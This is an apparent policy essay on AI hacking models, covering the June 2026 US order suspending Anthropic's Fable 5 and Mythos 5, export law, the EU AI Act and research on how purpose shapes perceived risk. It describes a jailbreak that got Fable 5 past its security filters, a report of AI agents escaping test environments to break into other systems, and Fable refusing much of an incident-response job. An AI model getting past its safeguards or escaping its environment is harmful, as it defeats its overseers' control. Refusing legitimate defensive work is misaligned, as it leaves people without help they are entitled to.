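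More money would probably speed up repair, because much of the delay seems to come from flaws waiting for someone's attention. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a project focused on repairs. When this security company privately reported several flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for writing web software, the maintainers wrote and adopted all eight fixes within hours. Some flaws are harder to fix, and some projects don't have maintainers who can respond right away. Anthropic's own average for fixing a serious flaw was two weeks, which is still very short compared with the backlog.

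Funders could pay existing maintainers to work more hours, or pay outside experts to discard false alarms before maintainers see them. New programmers would take longer to help because they would have to learn the code first. AI models can also write patches, and OSS Scanner includes them when it can. Someone who knows the project still has to check each patch, because a bad change to a widely used library could break the programs that rely on it. Paying to find more flaws would do little for a project that already has more reports than it can handle.

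The money could also be used to reduce the code that attackers can reach, so that maintainers have less to repair urgently. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes Anthropic's study of 25 open-source projects. In OpenSSH, which administrators use to control computers remotely, strangers could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before logging in, although the feature was off by default. The next version put about 20% of the code out of their reach. A change like this protects against undiscovered flaws in that code. It doesn't help with flaws in code that must stay reachable, and users still have to install the new version.

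Funding for maintainers would not make users install fixes. OpenAI's $1 billion programme for people who protect essential services comes closer to addressing that problem, because it includes training and technical support. A clinic with an old scanner might need a technician to move it onto a separate network, or a new scanner that staff can update without cancelling appointments.

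## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview from the public. In June 2026, the US government restricted two newer Anthropic models, one of which was already on general sale.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. They differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters passed requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to Opus 4.8, an older and less powerful model. Mythos 5 had no such safeguards for security work and went only to selected members of Project Glasswing. It was far better than Opus 4.8 at writing exploits. Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on security tests, because Opus 4.8 was in effect handling the requests.

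This pairing let Anthropic sell most of the model's abilities to everyone. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that less than 5% of sessions triggered a safeguard. The restrictions mainly affected people who work in the blocked fields. For example, the model could predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Anthropic feared that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so it sent most biology questions to Opus 4.8 and planned a separate programme for approved researchers.

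The arrangement's weakness is that Fable 5 still has all of Mythos 5's abilities behind its filters. A *jailbreak* is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Anyone who found one for Fable 5 would have something close to Mythos 5 without being vetted. Before the launch, outside testers searched for a universal jailbreak for more than 1,000 hours without finding one, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

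### Nineteen days in June

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models without a licence, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide |
| 26 June | The department let listed organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdrew the controls on both models |
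| 1 July | Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 |

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on a Friday. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the US, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Willison (2026), who was sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute to see how long his access would last, lost it at 9:59pm.

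### What the government said, and what others said for it

The government's stated reason for the order was espionage. The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. A Reuters story in the Miami Herald (2026) adds that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models. Lutnick did not explain what those users would do with them.

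The claim that a jailbreak prompted the order comes from Anthropic and the press. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the letter gave no details and that its "understanding" was that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's first statement had mentioned only the identification of minor, already known vulnerabilities.

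News reports gave other details that officials have not confirmed. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, connects the order to a jailbreak that a well-known figure published on X on 10 June. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. When a member of Congress asked about this in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the government's export-control bureau, would neither confirm nor deny it. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said that another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), makes such assessments. The government has not published the assessment behind this order, so outsiders have little except Anthropic's account to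 judge it by.

### Whether one jailbreak justifies a recall

Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not cause the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It believes every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses, so applying this standard consistently would stop almost every new release.

Anthropic's best evidence is a comparison with other models. It reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but other people with the Amazon report could repeat them fairly easily.

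Anthropic says Fable 5 blocked such harmless work as a safety margin. Because a classifier makes mistakes, the company set it to block many requests that were probably benign. A jailbreak that gets only into this margin unlocks work that other models do every day. A worse one unlocks a particular harmful ability, and a universal one unlocks most harmful abilities. Anthropic says the Amazon technique reached only the margin.

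However, the comparison shows only what this jailbreak exposed, not whether a much worse one would soon follow. The pairing makes that possibility more serious, because a complete failure of Fable 5's safeguards would have exposed the best hacking model in the world rather than an ordinary one. Suppose public access to Fable 5 was worth 1 unit a day, and each day of criminals having its full abilities would have done 200 units of harm. Then a pause was worthwhile if the chance of a complete failure during it was above 0.5%. A government that had just learned of a jailbreak, three days after the launch, could reasonably have estimated a higher chance.

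This argument supports a short pause with a review date, during which testers try to extend the jailbreak, but Lutnick's order applied "until further notice". The argument also applies only to Fable 5. Mythos 5 already did security work without the safeguards that the jailbreak bypassed, so the jailbreak did not make it more dangerous. The government may have had separate worries about who was using Mythos 5, but then it needed evidence about Glasswing's members.

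A smaller step might have worked as well. The government could have first asked Anthropic to train a better classifier, which is how the company eventually fixed the problem. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked whether the government had done so in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard.

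Anthropic has since proposed a scoring system to make such judgements more consistent, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. Anthropic drafted these measures after the dispute and they predictably favour its side, but the first rightly accounts for substitution.

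### Nationality as a measure of risk

The order covered all foreign nationals, regardless of their country or what they wanted to do. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick applied it this broadly even though the regulation he relied on is about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia. A Canadian who protects a hospital's network would have needed a licence that an American who extorts money from hospitals would not.

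The rule excluding foreign nationals would have worked best against people who posed little risk. Nationality is some evidence of the danger the government named, because nearly all Chinese and Russian intelligence officers are foreign nationals, and a perfectly enforced rule would have excluded them. But about 95% of the world's people are also foreign nationals, and almost none of them are spies. An intelligence service is also unusually well placed to obtain a false American identity or pay an American to use the model.

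For Mythos 5, the rule was cruder than the vetting it overrode. Anthropic had already selected the organizations that could use the model, and their foreign employees had passed whatever checks those organizations make. Some of Anthropic's foreign employees had presumably helped build the model.

The choice of nationality makes more sense as a legal tool than as a measure of risk. Export law gave the government a quick way to act against one company, and it deals with foreigners. Kessler told Congress that this kind of letter does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review licence applications, and that this one did not go through interagency review.

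It is doubtful that export law allowed the order. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the government had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model stays on its server and only an answer crosses the border. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export-control bureau advised companies that using software remotely in this way is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the bureau lacked it.

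The government could reply that people with access to a model can slowly take it through *distillation*, in which a competitor asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained of Chinese companies doing this. In response, the Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to working out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. This is sometimes possible, but the regulations still do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the US as an export. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein offers another theory, that a particular answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. Controls based on this theory would cover dangerous answers, such as a working exploit, and not answers to a foreigner's questions about grammar, but Lutnick's letter named the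 models rather than their answers.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. The government withdrew the controls a week later.

### What defenders lost

Defenders who used Fable 5 probably lost little security help, because Opus 4.8 had already been answering most of their security questions and stayed available. Fable 5's other users, such as programmers and analysts, lost the most from the shutdown, though their work had nothing to do with the government's concern.

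Glasswing's members lost more, because they had the version that could write exploits. Those on the government's list waited two weeks to regain access. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that around 100 organizations regained access this way. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for other members, including its international partners, although the department no longer required a licence. Repairing a flaw in widely used software protects Americans wherever the work is done, so leaving the foreign partners until last delayed some of the protection the government wanted.

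Even so, the loss may have been modest. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models. If Mythos Preview was one of them, members could go back to a model only slightly worse at security tasks. Maintainers were also repairing flaws much more slowly than Glasswing was finding them, so two weeks without the newest model probably delayed few repairs. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published how much work stopped.

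The fix caused a longer-lasting problem. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often than the old one did, though it does not say how much more often. When Hugging Face's responders tried to analyse the break-in at their company that July, Fable was one of the models that refused much of the work. Nobody has shown that the new classifier caused Fable's refusals, and the old one might have blocked the work too.

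Anthropic loosened the restriction within months. The system card for a newer public model, Fable 5.1, says that it lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code, as Anthropic already allowed with Opus 5. In June, getting Fable to find vulnerabilities had counted as a jailbreak, and it was most of what the Amazon researchers had achieved. The change supports Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was minor, but it doesn't show that the exploit the model wrote in one case was minor too.

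### How the ban ended

The government eased the controls in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the first letter, in which Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for the listed partners. Fable 5 stayed under the controls for four more days, although it was the version with more safeguards. This sequence makes sense if the government trusted vetting more than filters.

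Lutnick attributed the second step to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW, Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic listed more specific commitments, promising designated officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

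None of these commitments involves checking anyone's nationality. Foreign nationals got Fable 5 back on the same terms as Americans, which suggests that the government was mainly worried about the safeguards. The government did not publish a test that Anthropic had to pass. The members of Congress had asked what criteria would end the ban and who would decide, and another developer in the same position would still need those answers.

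### US policy since June

The government already had a plan for such models when it wrote to Anthropic. By May, five leading American developers had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. On 2 June, President Trump went further by signing an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

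The order directs officials to design a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Ten days later the Commerce Department demanded a licence under a different law, to which that limit does not apply.

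Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the executive order. Companies are less free to refuse a voluntary scheme when refusing may lead to a ban. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Developers had already adapted by late June. Mayer Brown reports that on the day Mythos 5 partly returned, another developer limited a new release to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who the partners were.

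Officials finished the detailed framework in August but showed it only to participating companies, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, according to Conner. Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them. That reason does not apply to the procedure, such as how a company can contest a decision. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes a further worry that companies with access to the rules get a head start on those without it.

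The executive order also deals mainly with the period before release. Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards with the government for weeks before the launch, but the disputed jailbreak still emerged afterwards. A 30-day preview would not necessarily have changed that. The public part of the policy does not specify how serious a later failure must be before the government withdraws a model.

In the autumn the White House gave companies more of the responsibility. Six of them signed a one-page accord on 29 September, promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president called this "self-policing". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies and officials set the first deadlines on 3 December. The companies are to form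 an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. Auditors could find weak safeguards before a rival's researchers do. But the accord is voluntary too, and it does not replace the export-control powers the government used in June.

### Purpose and capability in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts many AI systems by their *intended purpose*, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system that ranks job applicants is high-risk and has to meet strict requirements, while one that ranks songs is not high-risk, even if the two work in much the same way.

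Regulating by intended purpose suits a product with one job, because the provider knows what that job is and a regulator can ask what would happen if the product did it badly. It fits Fable 5 poorly, because Anthropic sells the model for almost any kind of work and would never list breaking into servers among its purposes. A law based only on intended purpose would barely cover the ability that worried the US government. It would also reward providers for describing their products vaguely.

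The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models, but legislators added them during the negotiations. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Providers must test these models, including by simulating attacks, and reduce the serious risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

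The two approaches can apply to the same model. If a company built a recruitment tool on Fable 5, the purpose-based rules would cover the tool, while Anthropic would remain responsible for the underlying model. Under the second approach, it would be hard to treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as unrelated products, because they share the same weights and therefore the same underlying capability. The classifiers would count as a way of reducing the risk.

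Capability is harder to measure than a stated purpose. The Act therefore presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate other models. Anyone with the training records can check the number of operations, but it is a poor measure of how well a model hacks. The American test measures hacking directly, but outsiders cannot check it.

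The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before requiring anything, it may open a dialogue with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. The June dispute also ended in promises, but the Act sets out in advance who can demand them and on what grounds.

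The Commission has used these powers cautiously so far. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after AI agents from both companies escaped from test environments and broke into other systems. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If they are right, purpose still matters under the capability rules, and those rules could fail to cover a model that breaks into a company's servers because its developer was only testing it.

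## How an activity's purpose changes the risk people see in it

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators treat a system more or less strictly depending on its purpose. This makes sense when the purpose affects the danger. But psychologists have found that a bad purpose can make an activity seem more dangerous even when the purpose doesn't affect the actual danger.

O'Connor, Relihan and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments Impact Perceived Risks From COVID-19 Exposure*, tested whether someone's reason for going out changes how risky others think the outing is, even though the virus spreads the same way whatever the reason. In January 2021, 841 Americans read short stories about people who might have caught COVID-19. In one, a man is stuck in a lift with five strangers for 25 minutes. Depending on the version, he was rushing to restore an elderly neighbour's air conditioning in dangerous heat,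 going to send a work document, or going to buy cocaine. Participants rated his risk of infection from that event alone, from 1 (safest) to 10 (most dangerous).

Other stories varied whether the person chose the exposure. In one, a woman spends two minutes in a small room with 12 friends, either because she decided to drop in on their party or because her roommate had planned a party without telling her.

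| Comparison | Difference in perceived risk, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Morally bad reason compared with good | 0.10 higher |
| Morally neutral reason compared with good | 0.04 higher (could be chance) |
| Intentional exposure compared with unintentional | 0.15 higher |

A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread. These differences are small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.10 standard deviations means a randomly chosen rating of a bad-reason story would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a good-reason story about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the reason had no effect.

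The reasons changed people's moral opinions much more. In an earlier test of the stories, people rated the bad reasons between 1.2 and 3.0 points more immoral than the good ones on a seven-point scale. The researchers also varied how important each errand was, but found no clear effect on perceived risk.

Relihan-Johnson (2018), in *What's Wrong is Wrisky*, had already found that people saw more risk in acts with bad intentions, but mostly saw similar risk in acts with good and ambiguous ones. The COVID-19 results suggest that good reasons may have had little effect because they were not much better morally than the neutral ones. The moral gap between the bad and neutral reasons was about twice as large as the gap between the neutral and good ones, and the gap in perceived risk was also roughly twice as large. This explanation is simpler than supposing that a bad purpose raises perceived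 risk but a good one does not lower it.

Some of the effect may also come from reasonable inference. A reader might imagine that a cocaine user lives in a different sort of building, with neighbours who are more likely to be infected. O'Connor and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that someone who already disapproves of Joe might invent such details to justify a high rating.

Medical experts may also confuse how risky an activity is with whether people ought to do it. In July 2020, the Texas Medical Association published a chart that ranked going to the beach as riskier than sitting in a doctor's waiting room, although researchers already knew that COVID-19 spread less easily outdoors. The association may have been picturing a very crowded beach, however, so the chart is weaker evidence than the experiment.

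### Children left alone

An earlier study, *No Child Left Alone* (Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka, 2016), found a much larger effect. Its six experiments had 1,328 participants in total, according to UC Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016). The experiments used stories about parents who leave a child alone, and within each story only the parent's reason for leaving changed.

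Macmillan Learning's *I'm Morally Outraged, Therefore That Child Is in Danger!* reprints two versions of a story in which a ten-month-old baby sleeps for 45 minutes in a locked car in a cool underground garage. Participants rated the danger to the baby at 5.47 out of 10 on average when the mother had been hit by a car and knocked unconscious, and at 8.28 when she was meeting a lover.

If anything, the second baby should be safer because, as Sarnecka points out, parents who plan an absence can take precautions, whereas after the accident nobody knew the baby was there. Participants could still have reasoned that a mother who leaves a baby for an affair is probably careless in other ways. The story specifies the place and the time, but not whether she fastened the straps properly.

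The accident and the affair were the two extremes, and reasons such as work or volunteering produced ratings in between. It is unclear why this difference, 2.8 points, is so much larger than in the COVID-19 study. O'Connor and colleagues suggest that their own participants' ratings were already too high to rise much. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the most common rating in the child study was 10. Americans may disapprove more strongly of leaving a baby than of Joe's errand.

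The journal later published a correction to the child study. Thomas and Stanford also co-wrote the COVID-19 paper, which still describes the main finding the same way.

In GBH's *Why do we judge parents for putting kids at perceived but unreal risk* (2016), Stanford says he suspects that people raise their estimates of danger to justify their outrage, and that the higher estimates then produce more outrage. This feedback loop could explain how a norm against leaving children alone grew stronger while violent crime fell. The experiments support the first step, but they did not follow anyone's opinions over time.

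### Sports with the same death rate

*Gratuitous risk* (Ebert, Durbach and Field, 2024) describes a survey in which 2,060 people in the UK each read about one person doing one sport. The researchers gave the same death rate, about 1 in 160,000, for all six sports. Respondents still rated rock climbing and ski touring as the most dangerous and golf as the least.

Comparing golf with climbing does not isolate the effect of purpose, because the two sports differ in many other ways. Respondents may have been thinking of injuries as well as deaths, though the researchers doubt that injuries explain the whole difference. A closer test compared people who did a sport for its own sake with people who did it to raise money for charity. Respondents rated the fundraisers as clearly less reckless. They also rated the fundraisers' danger slightly lower, by about a third of a point on a nine-point scale,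 but that difference could be due to chance. The survey was large enough to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed one as small as the COVID-19 study found.

The death rate had surprisingly little effect. Raising it a hundredfold, to 1 in 1,600, increased the average danger rating from 4.22 to 4.48, a difference that could be due to chance. Each respondent saw only one of the two rates, and many may not have known whether 1 in 1,600 was high without the other rate to compare it with, even though the survey told them that the daily risk of a fatal accident in the UK is about one in a million.

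Respondents also disapproved more of athletes with dependants, rating them as more reckless, but didn't think they were in more danger. This is reasonable, because having a family to support makes a person's death more harmful but doesn't make an avalanche more likely.

### Blame or dislike

One explanation for these results is moral blame. People want their view of the facts to fit their moral judgement, so after deciding that Joe is doing something wrong, they look for reasons to think it will end badly. Relihan-Johnson describes an experiment by Liu and Ditto in which moral arguments changed factual beliefs. Participants who read an essay calling the death penalty wrong in itself became less convinced that it deters crime than those who read an essay defending the penalty.

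Another explanation is the *affect heuristic*, a mental shortcut in which people judge an activity by how they feel about it. They see low risk and high benefit in activities they like, and the reverse in activities they dislike. This explanation does not require them to blame anyone. Someone who finds snakes disgusting might overestimate the danger of keeping one without thinking the owner has done anything wrong.

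Both explanations fit the cocaine story, because most people who blame Joe for buying it probably also dislike what he did. The car accident is more informative, since it is horrible but the mother is mostly blameless. If unpleasant feelings in general made people see more danger, the accident should have raised the danger ratings. Participants saw less danger, which favours the blame explanation. However, the affect heuristic is about feelings towards the activity or the person, so it could also explain this result if participants felt sympathy for the injured mother.

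A better experiment would vary blame and liking separately. In one version, Joe might get stuck in the lift on his way to unblock a stranger's toilet, which is unpleasant but admirable. In another, he might be going to see a band that the reader loves, after breaking a promise to visit a sick friend. Readers should see more risk in the concert version if blame matters more, and in the toilet version if liking does.

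O'Connor and colleagues suggest measuring people's feelings directly and checking whether those feelings explain the effect on perceived risk. This would help, but moral judgements often begin as gut feelings, so a measure of feeling would also capture some blame. The researchers think both mechanisms could contribute, perhaps along with a belief that bad things happen to bad people.

The child study gives some evidence against a third possibility, that people rate a risk as high merely to express disapproval. Thomas and colleagues expected the effect to shrink when participants could also rate how wrong the parent's behaviour was, but UC Irvine reports that it grew. According to GBH, asking participants to list specific things that might happen to the child made no difference.

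### Risk and benefit in surveys about AI

Surveys about AI find the pattern that the affect heuristic predicts, in which things that seem riskier also tend to seem less beneficial. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 things that AI might do or be within ten years. Each person rated 15 of them for risk, benefit and overall value. Across the 71 topics, average perceived risk and average perceived benefit had a correlation of −0.52.

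There were exceptions. People thought that having AI create valuable art was fairly safe but useless, and that self-driving cars were both useful and risky.

The relationship was stronger when the researchers compared people instead of topics. People who saw more risk in AI generally saw less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. In a related study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues put the same topics to 119 academics who work on AI and found a correlation of only −0.30. Experts may rely less on a general feeling about AI and judge its risks and benefits more independently of each other. But these experts were volunteers, many recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so they may also differ from the public in ways unrelated to expertise.

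These correlations don't show that an activity's purpose changes how much risk people see in it. Brauner and colleagues never had people rate the same capability with two different purposes. Their topics included AI destroying humanity and AI improving our health, which differ in outcome as well as purpose. Even an unbiased person would rate the first as more dangerous and less useful.

Real risks and benefits can also be related. If people judged the risks and benefits of a hundred medical chatbots perfectly, and the chatbots differed only in accuracy, their ratings would still be negatively correlated.

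The choice of topics can create a correlation where none exists. Suppose that risk and benefit are unrelated, and that possible AI uses divide equally into four groups: risky and useful, risky and useless, safe and useful, and safe and useless. If researchers leave out the last group because nobody finds it interesting, all the remaining safe uses are useful but only half the risky ones are. The correlation is then −0.5, almost exactly what the survey found. Brauner and colleagues mention this problem, known as Berkson's paradox. Their list did include some topics that people thought both safe and useless, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole correlation. Selection is also a less natural explanation for the differences between people, who all rated topics from the same list.

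### Two descriptions of one capability

A company could describe a model that writes exploits as a tool for testing hospital defences, while a critic could describe it as a tool for breaking into networks. The experiments suggest that people would see more risk under the critic's description, even though the function is the same. This is an inference, because the studies of lifts, children and sports were not about AI, and the AI surveys did not compare two descriptions of one capability.

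Some difference between the two ratings would be justified. "Testing hospital defences" suggests that the hospital has agreed, and an authorized test is less likely to hurt anyone than a break-in. In the COVID-19 stories, the purpose had no such connection with the danger. It would be a mistake to let the description change one's estimate of what the model can do, or of what would happen if criminals used it.

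People might overlook the hazard after reading the company's description, or the benefit after reading the critic's. The affect heuristic would be especially misleading here because it leads people to assume that something with high benefit has low risk, and vice versa, while the risk and benefit of an inseparable capability tend to rise together.

The size of the effect is hard to predict. Suppose half of the public rates a model's danger above some level. If the critic's description raised ratings by 0.10 standard deviations, as a bad reason did in the COVID-19 study, that share would rise to about 54%. An effect as large as the one in the story about the baby would raise it much more. Many people strongly disapprove of hacking hospitals, which is a reason to expect an effect larger than 0.10 standard deviations, but only a direct test can settle this.

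In such a test, all participants could read that a model has written an exploit and that its owner keeps the file on a server with specified security. One group would read that the owner tests hospitals' security under contract, another that the owner extorts money from hospitals, and a third would read nothing about the purpose. All three would estimate the chance that a thief steals the file within a year, which the owner's purpose should make little difference to. Comparing the first two groups with the third would show whether a good purpose lowers perceived risk or only a bad one raises it. The researchers would need about 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations between two groups.

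Stanford uses the child study to argue that officials should legally define danger to children by actual, demonstrable risk and not leave it to the intuitions of bystanders, police officers or social workers. Similarly, before officials hear what a developer says an AI model is for, they could measure how many working exploits it writes. Asking them to think harder about the dangers may not be enough, since listing specific dangers did not help the participants in the child study.

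## How purpose affects what people would spend on safety

If a bad purpose makes an activity seem more dangerous, people won't necessarily spend more on making it safer, because they can also accept the risk or try to stop the activity altogether. Someone who wants the activity to end may refuse to pay anything towards its safety.

Public-health researchers distinguish *harm reduction*, which makes an activity safer for those who do it, from *prevalence reduction*, which reduces how many people do it. Economists try to measure how much people value safety by their *willingness to pay*, the most a person would give up for a stated reduction in risk.

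Suppose a company stores working exploits on a server, and better security would halve the chance that a thief steals them and uses them against hospitals. The company's use of the exploits might affect how much the public would pay for that security, and there are plausible reasons it could raise or lower the amount.

| The company's purpose | Why people might pay more | Why they might pay less |
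|---|---|---|
| Worthy, such as testing hospitals' defences | The work should continue, so it should be safe | The risk seems smaller, or worth accepting |
| Condemned, such as supplying extortionists | They are outraged by the harm | They would rather shut the company down |

A survey that asks only about paying for safety can hide these differences, because people may answer "nothing" for opposite reasons. In a hypothetical survey, 100 people read about the company that tests hospitals. Eighty would pay $50 each, and the other 20 would pay nothing because they accept the risk. Another 100 people read about the extortionists' supplier. Forty would pay $100 each, and the other 60 would pay nothing because they want the police to shut the supplier down. Both groups would pay an average of $40 per person.

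### Benefit and acceptable risk

In 1969, Chauncey Starr estimated how much risk people accept in return for a benefit. He assumed that society had found roughly the best balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so existing risks showed what people considered acceptable. On that assumption, acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit multiplies the acceptable risk by about eight. Starr also concluded that the public accepts about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards that bring the same benefit, such as food preservatives.

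Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, explain that researchers began asking people directly because they doubted Starr's assumptions. In a 1978 study led by Fischhoff, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and judged how much risk would be acceptable from each. There was little sign that participants saw the riskier items as more beneficial, as they should have if society had already found the right balance between risk and benefit. They thought current risks were generally too high, but the level of risk they would accept rose with the benefit they saw.

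People seem to tolerate more risk from a worthwhile activity, although the evidence for this comes from a small group. They wouldn't necessarily spend less on its safety. A patient may accept a dangerous operation because they need it, and still pay a great deal for a safer one.

People may also differ in how a benefit affects their view of risk. Slovic and colleagues describe research that found one group who saw some activities as both risky and highly beneficial, and another who saw highly beneficial activities as safe. If both groups heard that a company tests hospitals' defences, the first might pay to secure the company's server, while the second might see little reason to pay because they see little risk.

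### Paying more when people cause the harm

The closest evidence on spending comes from studies that vary the cause of a harm. In *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Kahneman, Ritov and colleagues (1993) asked people what they would pay to prevent or remedy threats to public health or the environment. They attributed the threats to either human or natural causes. People offered significantly more when humans were the cause, but the difference was not large. Standard economic theory predicts no difference, because it assumes that people care only about the outcome.

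In a field experiment in the Netherlands, Bulte, de Zeeuw and colleagues (2005, *The effect of varying the causes of environmental problems*) similarly found that people would pay significantly more to correct problems that humans had caused, a result they call the "outrage effect". They found no support for a separate effect of moral responsibility.

Both studies relied on what people said they would pay. Shreedhar and Mourato (2019) instead measured donations to charity in a laboratory, after participants watched videos about bats, lions or the savanna where both live. Some of the videos explained how humans were endangering the animals. Among donors, those who had seen this explanation gave more.

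However, a harm can have a human cause even when the activity that produces it has a worthy purpose, as when a factory that makes medicines pollutes a river. People can also pay to clean up the river without helping the polluter, whereas paying to secure the server of the extortionists' supplier would protect the supplier's business as well as protecting hospitals from thieves. Outrage is therefore more likely to increase spending on repairing the damage than on making a condemned activity safer.

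### When people would rather stop an activity

*Moral Outrage and Opposition to Harm Reduction* (MacCoun, 2012) reports three studies of the choice between making an activity safer and stopping it. The studies measured support for policies, not how much people would spend. In the first, a 2004 telephone survey, 1,050 Californians each considered one activity and gave an opinion on both approaches.

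| Activity | Favoured efforts to stop it | Favoured making it safer | Proposed way to make it safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin use | 85% | 50% | Clean needles |
| Smoking | 72% | 65% | Less harmful tobacco |
| Teenage sex | 53% | 64% | Free condoms |
| Skateboarding | 23% | 86% | Parks with safety equipment |

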